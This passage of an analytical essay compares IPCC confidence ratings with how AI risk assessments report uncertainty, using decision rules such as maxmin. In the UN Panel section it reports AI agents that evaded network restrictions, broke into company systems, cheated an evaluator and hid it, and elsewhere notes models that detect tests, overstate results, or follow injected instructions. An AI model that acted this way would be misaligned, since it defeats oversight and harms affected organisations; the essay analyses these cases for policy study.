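The sea-level authors collected whole probability distributions and sorted them into tiers, so their work is very probably the AR6 example that Bradley and colleagues had in mind in their 2025 reply to Harris. According to Kopp and colleagues, the sea-level authors thought of using tiers independently of an earlier proposal to present sea-level projections in tiers of confidence.

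The wider p-box includes everything in the narrower one, so the distributions nest as the model requires, but AR6's confidence ratings don't follow the model. In the model a larger set has higher confidence, so the range of 0.63–1.60 m should have at least as much confidence as the range of 0.63–1.01 m inside it. AR6 gave the wider range the lower rating.

Suppose a planner wants at most a 17% chance, under every distribution in the set she uses, that the sea will exceed the level she designs for. She would plan for 1.01 m with the narrower, medium-confidence set and 1.60 m with the wider, low-confidence one. If she applied Hill's rule to the published labels, she would use the medium-confidence set for a power station and might settle for the low-confidence set for a car park, which would give the power station less protection than the car park.

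The labels make more sense as ratings of the evidence for each method. Evidence on the collapse of ice cliffs was judged to be limited and agreement low, so any range that includes it was given low confidence. This follows the IPCC's guidance, but the rating applies to what goes into a projection, while Bradley and colleagues rate the resulting probability statement.

AR6 also avoids an outright contradiction, because its two ranges describe slightly different things. The medium-confidence range covers only the rise from processes that AR6 could project with at least medium confidence, but a planner needs to know the total rise from all causes. AR6 makes no medium-confidence statement about that total and does not formally assess a likelihood for the wider range.

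She could still use the two p-boxes with Hill's rule if she relabeled the narrower one as her lowest confidence level and the wider one as the next level up. She would have to decide whether to call the wider one medium or high confidence without help from the experts' ratings. The example supports Bradley and colleagues' claim that authors can sort distributions into tiers, but "confidence" has a different meaning in the sea-level work than in theirs.

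### Whether to spend money on low-confidence projections

The dispute is over what planners should do with the wider range. Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison (2025) propose that no one should base near-term adaptation on a scientific claim until a diverse group of experts has reached at least medium confidence in it from several independent lines of good evidence. They warn that money spent in response to premature results may go to the wrong projects, and that planners will suffer "whiplash" when the results change.

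Their main example is a 2016 study by Robert DeConto and David Pollard, whose model included collapsing ice cliffs and projected rapid sea-level rise from Antarctica. Planners quickly adopted its high projections, but Lipscomb and colleagues think they should have waited for other scientists to confirm them. The US government lowered its highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 m in 2017 to 2.0 m in 2022, after AR6, so a city project designed for 2.5 m would then have exceeded the official maximum.

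While the article was under review, Robert Kopp objected that its first version seemed to reject the whole field of decision making under deep uncertainty, which develops methods for cases where experts can't agree on the right model or the probabilities. He suspected that Lipscomb and colleagues really meant to criticize using such uncertain information in methods designed for known probabilities, such as cost-benefit analysis. In their *Responses to Community Comments*, they largely agreed. They accept using low-confidence science in long-term planning, as long as it does not trigger spending too early.

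Kopp also pointed out that experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different emissions, yet planners use climate projections that depend on them. If such disagreement ruled out action, planners could not use any projection more than 20 or 30 years ahead. Lipscomb and colleagues answered that a claim can deserve medium confidence without having a probability. They said that a broad group of experts had examined the emissions scenarios in an open process, whereas planners had adopted the ice-cliff projections from a single paper.

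The glaciologist Jeremy Bassis found little evidence for any of the rules that ice-sheet models use for how icebergs break off, and no evidence that the ice fronts will stay where they are. He argued that, by the article's own standard, planners might have to reject every projection of sea-level rise. Lipscomb and colleagues replied that the IPCC's medium-confidence projections are credible enough to act on.

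That answer doesn't fully meet the objection. The planner applies the threshold only to the claim that ice cliffs will collapse. By leaving their collapse out of her calculation, she is in effect assuming that it will add nothing, and AR6 does not express medium confidence in that assumption. In terms of the nested sets, she has chosen a smaller set, and she needs enough confidence in it for her decision.

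Lipscomb and colleagues have a stronger argument about cost. A city that spends money on a higher sea wall cannot spend it on hospitals or on protection against current floods. Hill's rule allows this argument, since it can also count against protective measures, but it requires the planner to compare the two mistakes instead of excluding one in advance.

Judy Lawrence, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Robert Lempert, who work on planning under deep uncertainty, feared that the proposal would make governments wait for certainty before adapting. This concern is partly misplaced, since the article asks only for medium confidence. It rejects a high-confidence threshold as too strict, partly because opponents of climate action could use scientific doubt to delay it. The remaining dispute is mainly about large spending that cannot wait, such as for a barrier that takes decades to plan and build.

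### Plans that can change later

*The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two ways to plan. In the traditional approach, experts agree on a prediction and planners then choose the best policy for it, which tempts experts to sound more certain than they are. In decision making under deep uncertainty, planners test their options against many plausible futures and look for an option that does acceptably well in most of them. They also decide in advance which developments would make them change the plan.

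For example, suppose a town could spend 16 on a wall for a 1.6 m rise, or 12 on a wall for a 1 m rise with foundations strong enough to carry an extension, which would cost another 6. If *q* is the probability that the town will need the extension, the expected cost of the second plan is 12 + 6 × *q*, which is less than 16 if *q* is below two-thirds. If the town thinks *q* is below two-thirds, it can therefore build the lower wall without settling the dispute about ice cliffs. But it must have time to add the extension, and a rapid collapse in Antarctica might leave too little.

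Governments already use such methods. Flood managers in New Zealand and the Netherlands plan sequences of actions and can switch between them as conditions change. The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states tested how different ways of managing the Colorado River would perform across a wide range of futures. AR6 supports this kind of planning with a figure that shows when sea-level rise might pass milestones from 0.5 to 2 m, at both confidence levels. For the lower milestones, the main uncertainty is when the sea will reach them rather than whether it will.

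Unlike Hill's rule, these methods can work with a list of plausible futures that have no probabilities, and they usually keep objectives such as cost and safety separate instead of combining them into one utility. Planners still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to test, and Hill's rule gives them a principle for making that choice. The rule does not include advice to look for plans that can change, but planners can use it to compare such plans once someone proposes them.

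### What planning guidance recommends

The IPCC came close to a stakes-dependent rule in its 2019 special report on the oceans and ice. The report observed that people planning investments they can easily adapt often prefer the likely range. Those deciding on critical infrastructure also consider higher values, including some from lower-confidence methods such as expert surveys. AR6 repeated the advice to look above the likely range when risk tolerance is low. Neither report specifies how much must be at stake before a planner should do so, or how to choose between options afterwards.

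Some US states have specified which sea-level projections to use for different levels of risk tolerance. California's 2018 guidance recommended the 83rd percentile of the projections for decisions with low risk aversion, and an extreme scenario with no assigned probability for decisions with extremely high risk aversion. New Jersey's 2021 guidance recommends central projections for projects that can tolerate more risk, and levels with a less than 17% or less than 5% chance of being exceeded for projects that can tolerate less.

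Bradley's two kinds of caution help distinguish these rules. A New Jersey planner who moves from 17% to 5% accepts a smaller chance of flooding (a lower *κ*) but keeps the same set of distributions. California's extreme scenario lay outside its probability distribution. Using it was more like raising *γ*, because the planner no longer relied on that distribution to rule out a very large rise. Neither state described its choice as setting a required level of confidence, and no authority appears to use a rule that explicitly ties a confidence level to the stakes.

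A recent example comes from Hampton Roads, a low-lying coastal region in Virginia. *TransResAI* (2026), a paper on an AI system that answers questions about coastal transport planning, reports that the regional planning commission recommends engineers generate projections for each project from the US government's 2017 sea-level scenarios. They should then compare the costs and benefits of different ways to adapt under those scenarios, and choose the level to design for based on how much risk is acceptable for the project.

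This policy adjusts the design to the project, as Hill's rule would, but it leaves engineers to decide how much weight to give each federal scenario, which is the hardest step. The scenarios have no fixed probabilities, because the chance of exceeding each one depends on future emissions and on which ice-sheet projections one accepts. An engineer can calculate costs and benefits for each scenario, but those calculations don't settle the choice if a higher road is worth its cost in one scenario and not in another.

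## How AI risk assessments report uncertainty now

Like the Hampton Roads engineers, governments that read AI risk assessments often have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each possibility. To use Hill's rule, a government needs a clearly defined outcome, a probability range for it, and a level of confidence in that range. Ratings of evidence and agreement, like the IPCC's, would also help.

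Two international groups assess AI for governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and has since published shorter briefs on single topics. The older *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025, followed by an update that October and a second edition in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Panel and chairs the older report.

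### The UN brief on loss of control

The Panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (September 2026), examines an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing AI agents (systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) on cybersecurity tasks. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that should have stayed separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

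The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Assigning a probability to this would also require choosing a time period and deciding how often control must fail before it is no longer reliable. OpenAI's agents evaded their restrictions, but the activity stopped, so readers could disagree about whether the incident was a loss of control.

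The Panel gives no probability or date for severe loss of control. It rightly adds that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable, so the missing probability should not be treated as zero. But every probability from 0 to 100% then remains open. Suppose safeguards cost 20 and would prevent a loss of 100. Under the maxmin rule, the government should adopt them, even if they cost 99. The unanimity rule does not rank the options at either price. The government's cautiousness coefficient makes no difference, because there is only one set of priors to choose from.

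In the press release, Bengio names three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Experts might find these easier to assess than loss of control itself. But readers could not work out the probability of all three together from the separate assessments, for the same reason that the farmer could not combine separate findings about dry and cold weather. If the Panel judged each condition likely (66% or more), the chance of all three together could still be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

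The brief's evidence comes from disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, and wider research. The Panel's immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious lesson is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and knowingly break safety instructions. A government that believed only the first lesson would tighten security rules, but if it believed the second, it might want to change how companies train AI.

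In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the Panel treats the incident mainly as a failure of alignment instead of corporate oversight, and neglects corporate liability. They also ask why the Panel chose this case for its first brief, and criticise it as opaque. The press release puts the cybersecurity lapses first, so the criticism of its emphasis seems a little strong. But readers still cannot tell from it how well the evidence supports each explanation. Bengio notes that researchers have seen misaligned goals elsewhere, but one incident cannot show how often such failures happen.

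### The UN Panel's preliminary report

The Panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is also how the IPCC describes its own work. The Panel's members wrote the *Preliminary Report* within three months of their first meeting. They promise to evaluate data without undue optimism or pessimism, but the report has no scale for likelihood or confidence and no stated policy on how to word uncertainty.

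A typical finding is that the gap between AI capabilities and the methods for managing their risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" could mean a probability of 1% or 60%. The Panel also uses "likely" in its everyday sense, for example when it writes that national security considerations will likely restrict access to the most powerful models. An official who also reads IPCC reports could take this to mean a probability of at least 66%.

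The report contains many numbers, but most measure what AI systems or their users have done. For example, attackers who hid instructions in documents or code got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A hospital considering such an agent needs to know the probability that someone will attack it and do serious harm. The 84% is the highest success rate among attacks already launched, so the hospital would have to estimate that probability itself.

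When forecasts differ, the Panel often lists them side by side. Conservative estimates of AI's contribution to total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital) are below 1% over ten years. Intermediate estimates put gross domestic product 5–7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. These forecasts measure different things, so a reader can't place them on a single scale. The Panel also does not rate how well each one is supported.

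It does give more weight to a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and experienced forecasters, with a median of about 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030. But it is unclear what the 1.2% measures. The main text describes it as AI's contribution to productivity, while a footnote describes it as total factor productivity growth, without mentioning AI's share. If the footnote is right, the 1.2% includes growth from other causes, and a finance ministry that followed the main text might add it to the growth it already expected and count some growth twice.

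According to the same footnote, most of the disagreement was within the survey's scenarios for AI progress, not between them, so experts who assumed the same progress still disagreed about how labour markets would absorb it. Most of the range would therefore remain even if experts agreed on how fast AI will advance. An IPCC-style rating of "low agreement" would not have shown where the disagreement lay.

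The Panel also explains some conflicts in the evidence. In the United States, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel concludes that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers only young workers, so part of the difference could come from the ages of the workers studied.

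The report's claim about elections varies in strength between chapters. An early chapter refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by AI-generated deepfakes of candidates. A later one notes that experts disagree about whether recent cases amount to AI-enabled interference, and suggests only that they may point to a recurring pattern. A fixed scale would make such differences easier to catch, because an editor would notice "high confidence" in one chapter and "medium confidence" in another more easily than a difference between two ordinary sentences. It would not guarantee consistency, as the IPCC's experience shows.

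The Panel comes closest to rating evidence when it lists areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include effects on the labour market, the effectiveness of governance, and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons. On biological weapons, the Panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise people need but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood, which fits the trade-off between confidence and precision.

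The list only gives examples, so the evidence on a topic it leaves out is not necessarily strong. It leaves out loss of control, although elsewhere in the report the Panel calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem.

The report has one overall statement about agreement among the 40 members. They share a "broad consensus", but no member has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell whether all the members accept a particular finding or several reject it.

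The Panel's later brief on how countries can build AI capacity is more about benefits than dangers. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary that the UN Innovation Network listed in November 2026, includes the finding that task-specific AI has already brought "documented benefits" in health and agriculture. A health ministry can infer from "documented" that some evidence exists, but before spending money it would need to know how large the benefits were and how often similar projects failed.

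### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe their task as synthesising evidence without making specific policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the draft, but the writers decided which comments to accept.

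This differs from the IPCC, whose member governments approve each line of the summaries. The AI report's writers can publish a finding that some governments would have blocked, but readers can infer less from its publication about who agrees with it. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or any government.

The governments that commissioned the report wanted institutions to be able to act on AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Doing so is close to applying expected utility theory, and it requires estimates of how likely the risks are. The 2026 edition moves towards providing them. Bengio writes in his foreword that it draws on new research by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts.

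One finding in its executive summary is about AI progress up to 2030. Bengio and colleagues write that it is "plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They give reasons for a slowdown, such as shortages of data or energy, and for an acceleration, such as AI that speeds up AI research. But the three paths cover almost everything that could happen, and calling them all plausible does not show which is more likely. A planner learns which futures to test, as in decision making under deep uncertainty, but cannot calculate an expected utility without probabilities for them.

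The summary is more informative where it separates whether a harm occurs from the extent of that harm. Bengio and colleagues write that the misuse of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. In the IPCC's terms, this might be high confidence that the harms occur and low confidence in any estimate of their extent. Even without a number, a police force could use this distinction to decide that it needs better statistics before further proof that the harms occur.

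When experts disagree, the report can present both positions. According to Computer Weekly, it does this for jobs, where some researchers expect new work to make up for the jobs that AI replaces and others expect widespread use of AI to significantly reduce employment and wages. The report calls a definitive assessment premature, but notes early signs that junior positions in fields such as writing and translation are most at risk. This describes the dispute fairly, but a labour ministry also needs to know whether the experts are evenly divided or one side is a small minority.

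Both international groups write about an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study its risks, so governments that wait for good evidence may act too late. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Both groups let governments decide how much confidence to require before acting, as the groups' mandates suggest they should.

Because AI is changing quickly, any rating also stays accurate for less time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That figure was soon out of date. IPCC ratings usually have to last for years, but much of the evidence on AI capabilities would need a new rating every few months.

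### What developers conclude from their tests

Developers also have to make decisions before they release a model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would help, but they acted on the possibility, presumably because such a weapon could kill so many people. Their reasoning resembles Hill's rule.

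But "could not rule out" is a poor guide to how serious the possibility is. A company might use the phrase because its model did alarmingly well on a demanding test, which is evidence of danger, or because the test was too weak to show anything. A government might want to restrict the model in the first case and pay for a better test in the second.

Passing a test is not entirely reassuring either. Models have become better at recognising tests, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, a hundred more tests of the same kind may add little information, unlike extra draws from Hill's urn.

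In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. The Panel notes that developers set their own thresholds for restricting a model, without standard evaluations or outside verification. One company could therefore restrict a model that another would not, much as two IPCC teams can give the same evidence different confidence levels. The Panel adds that government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, which makes it harder for outsiders to find out why companies' decisions differ.

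### Proposals for fixed scales

Some researchers have proposed more systematic ways to report AI risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows a method that engineers use for complex systems. It contains a fixed table of likelihood levels, each covering a range ten times lower than the one above:

| Level | Probability per attempt |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 10 or more |
| 7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
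| 6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A second table combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity to give a risk level from 0 to 9.

This scale distinguishes between small probabilities that the IPCC's scale groups together. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it includes both a 1 in 200 chance and a 1 in a million chance. For a disaster that would cost 100 million, the expected loss is 500,000 in the first case and 100 in the second. At the high end, however, the engineering scale's level 8 includes outcomes that the IPCC would call "unlikely" as well as those it would call "virtually certain". The engineering scale is therefore better suited to rare catastrophes, and the IPCC's to outcomes that could easily go either way.

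The probabilities are per attempt, so an assessor who reported level 4 without the number of attempts could make a frequent harm look rare. The Panel reports that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. Even if each of them had only one conversation, an outcome with a 1 in 100,000 chance per conversation would happen about 10,000 times a week.

Small probabilities are also hard to judge, as errors in the table show. It gives everyday examples to help assessors choose a level, but some are misplaced. Rolling two sixes with two dice three times in a row has a probability of 1 in 46,656, which belongs at level 4, but the table puts it at level 6. It also ranks a straight flush in poker as more probable than four of a kind, although a straight flush is more than 15 times rarer. An assessor who relied on these comparisons could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

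A likelihood level also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to the IPCC's pairing of likelihood and confidence. It suggests that an evaluator who is unsure how likely a model is to produce inaccurate information should report a range, such as 25–50%, instead of a single figure, such as 40%. This range would mean that the evaluator considers inaccurate information at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip.

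Suppose a buyer would reject the model if the chance of inaccurate information were above 45%. The buyer would accept it based on the single figure, but couldn't decide from the range alone. The paper also recommends a separate judgement of the "strength of knowledge" behind an assessment, which decision makers can use to choose whether to collect more data, go ahead or change their plans. This judgement does not grade the quality of the assessment, so an evaluator can do careful work and still report that little is known. That should make evaluators less tempted to overstate what they know.

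The strength-of-knowledge rating serves the same purpose as the IPCC's confidence level, but one range with one rating gives a decision maker only one set of priors. To choose a range according to the stakes, the buyer would need a second range from the evaluator, perhaps a wider one with stronger support.

Fixed terms would bring the same difficulties the IPCC has had, such as readers interpreting every probability as closer to 50% than intended. They could also make weak evidence seem authoritative if assessors called it "robust" after seeing only what developers had chosen to share. But ordinary words like "may" and "plausible" have no agreed meaning, and a rating of "limited evidence" would at least put the warning next to the finding. The Panel hopes its scientific character will make its findings comparable across regions, and shared terms would help with that.

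### A forecast with a number

Individual forecasters are often more willing to give probabilities. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term "Minimal AGI" for an AI that can do at least the kinds of mental tasks that people typically can. In November 2026, Digg reported that he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. This estimate can be used directly in an expected utility calculation, but it comes with no rating of the evidence behind it, and it is the opinion of one person at a company that is trying to build such a system.

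Legg's two figures still show what a second level of confidence could add. Suppose a firm can spend 60 on a product that will earn 100 if Minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and nothing if it doesn't. At 65%, the firm can expect a profit of 5. If it relies only on the claim that the chance is over 50%, its worst expected result is a loss of almost 10, so under the maxmin rule it wouldn't invest. The word "provisional" suggests that Legg is surer of the broader claim, but he would have to say how much support each claim has before the firm could choose which to use based on what it has at stake.

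The table compares these statements and proposals:

| Statement or proposal | Outcome | Probability | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel, severe loss of control | Defined in general terms | None | Company disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research |
| UN Panel, catastrophic outcomes | Examples only | "May" | No rating |
| UN Panel, productivity | Described in two ways | Median forecast | Explains where experts disagree, no rating |
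| Bengio and colleagues, AI progress to 2030 | Three broad paths | Each "plausible" | Reasons, but no rating beside the finding |
| Developers' tests for help with biological weapons | Meaningful help for novices | "Could not rule out" | Depends on how demanding the tests were |
| *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* | A harm, per attempt | Fixed levels in tenfold steps | Not part of the likelihood level |
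| *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* | Chosen by the evaluator | A range | Strength of knowledge |
| Shane Legg's forecast | Minimal AGI before 2028 | Over 50%, provisionally 65% | No rating |

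## What an AI risk assessment would have to report for the rule to work

The firm weighing Legg's forecast had two probabilities for Minimal AGI but did not know how much support either one had. A government deciding about an AI risk would have the same problem. Before it can choose a set of priors according to the stakes, it needs four things from an assessment:

- an outcome that someone can later check
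- a probability range for that outcome at two or more confidence levels
- an account of the evidence that lets a reader trace each range to its sources
- no decision by the assessors about how cautious the government should be

An AI risk assessment would have to define the event whose probability it reports. Otherwise, two assessors who put the probability of "severe loss of control" at 20% and 70% may have different events in mind. The assessment would also have to give probability ranges at several confidence levels, so that the government can choose between them. Hill warns that if assessors report only one range, its width may reflect their own values. Assessors would also need to mean the same thing by each confidence level, and something like Hill's urn scale might make that possible.

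An AI risk assessment could, for example, report the chance that within a year AI assistance will at least double the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Governments have reason to care about this because faster progress leaves less time to find and correct dangerous behaviour in each new model.

### Defining a doubling

AI progress has no natural unit. One candidate is effective compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the increase in effective compute between an older model and a more capable newer one as the factor by which the developer would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model with the algorithms of the older model's time, given about three months to adapt them. If a developer doubles its computing power and also finds algorithms that need half as much for the same result, effective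 compute grows fourfold.

Anthropic uses the same idea in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Progress has doubled when one year brings as much as two years would have at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. To double that progress, a developer would have to increase effective compute 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

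This is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three years of progress at the old rate. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes about ten times as much, because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

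*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a similar figure from informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, the pace of progress could have only doubled, so an assessment has to specify whether it means the speed of individual work or the pace of progress.

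The specimen also requires AI assistance to cause the doubling. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. On the simplest reading, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. For AI to multiply the pace by 2 with the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one.

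Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, so a finding that people can check has to be about something slightly different. For example, the finding could be that during 2027, Anthropic's models will improve on a named index at least twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that an independent evaluator will attribute at least half of the speed-up to AI. The attribution would still depend on judgement, but everyone would know in advance who would make it.

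### What the evidence measures

Four pieces of evidence from autumn 2026 seem relevant. The first is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The second is Google DeepMind's report on its own progress, which Decrypt described in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) compared a model's choice of experiments with human experts' choices.

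| Source | Developer or model | Quantity | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Pace of improvement on an internal index | No significant speed-up |
| Epoch AI | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Ability to invent a training method | 15% and 2% of the gain from a recent human method |
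| Jaffe and Sherburn | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Efficient use of experiments on eight research tasks | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |

Only METR measured the pace at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders can examine one part of the evidence, an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about task difficulty, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes models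 from other companies.

An estimate of "about twice" supports the specimen statement less strongly than it sounds. If the best estimate is exactly two and the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower, the chance that the pace has at least doubled is only one half. METR's estimate also covers the past year, while the specimen statement is about the next one, so the assessors would have to judge whether the faster pace will last. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration.

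Google DeepMind's October report doesn't contradict METR's, because one company can speed up while another does not. Google DeepMind's index had risen steadily even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But by late November, according to The News International (November 2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, which an assessor who relied on the October report alone would have missed.

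The other two studies test particular research skills. In Epoch AI's test, the models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, achieved little of the human method's gain and overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a separate coding agent ran them. The models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Both results can be right, because a model can be good at choosing experiments and poor at inventing methods. Neither study measures how much AI speeds up a company. Researchers may speed up a great deal if AI lets them try ten times as many of their own ideas, even if it never produces new ones.

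Faster progress could also come from a new kind of model, whether or not AI had helped to develop it. Epoch AI analysed four measures of capability across the field and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two separate trends fitted these best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as fast, for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

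### From the ranges to a decision

Suppose assessors weighed all this and gave the specimen outcome a probability of 40–80% with medium confidence and 10–95% with high confidence. These ranges are invented, and nobody has published a finding like this. Suppose also that the outcome would cause a loss of 100, and that a government can require safeguards that cost 30 and would prevent the loss. The safeguards are worth their cost if the probability of the outcome is above 30%.

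The safeguards have a certain cost of 30. Every prior in the medium-confidence set favours them, since the expected loss without them is at least 40. If the stakes require high confidence, the expected loss ranges from 10 to 95 across the priors. The unanimity rule then doesn't settle the choice, and a government that falls back on the status quo would have no safeguards. The maxmin rule favours the safeguards because their cost is below the worst expected loss of 95. The alpha rule also favours them if α is above about 0.24.

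How much the second range matters depends on the cost of the safeguards:

| Cost | Unanimity, medium | Unanimity, high | Maxmin, medium | Maxmin, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 10 to 40 | Safeguards | No verdict | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 40 to 80 | No verdict | No verdict | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| 80 to 95 | No safeguards | No verdict | No safeguards | Safeguards |
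| Above 95 | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |

A government that uses the maxmin rule would reach the same decision at both confidence levels unless the safeguards cost between 80 and 95, so the high-confidence range is usually not worth waiting for. But assessors who write for many governments don't know each government's costs or decision rule, so they can't tell which range will matter.

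The example equates faster progress with harm. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that models from July 2026 had crossed Anthropic's threshold for acceleration, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The government therefore also needs a finding on the probability of serious harm if the pace doubles.

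If the assessors put the chance of serious harm, given that the pace doubles, at 30–60% with medium confidence (another invented range), then the chance that the pace doubles and serious harm follows is between 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% and 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%. The ranges can be multiplied because the second finding assumes that the first outcome has happened, unlike the farmer's separate findings about dry and cold weather. At a cost of 30, the maxmin rule still favours the safeguards at medium confidence, but the unanimity rule no longer does.

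### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic already has a rule that links acceleration to safeguards. Its policy sets a threshold that the company reaches if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still greater acceleration.

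On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) quotes its reason in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*: "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's future research.

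Letting an expected doubling trigger the threshold can help a company act in time, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. An observed doubling would usually deserve more confidence than an expected one, but either is enough to trigger the threshold, so Anthropic has in effect decided to act at the lower level of confidence.

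But the policy doesn't define "expect". If it means that a doubling is more likely than not, the invented range of 40–80% would leave the question open, because part of the range is below 50%. Two people could accept the same finding and disagree about whether Anthropic had met its threshold.

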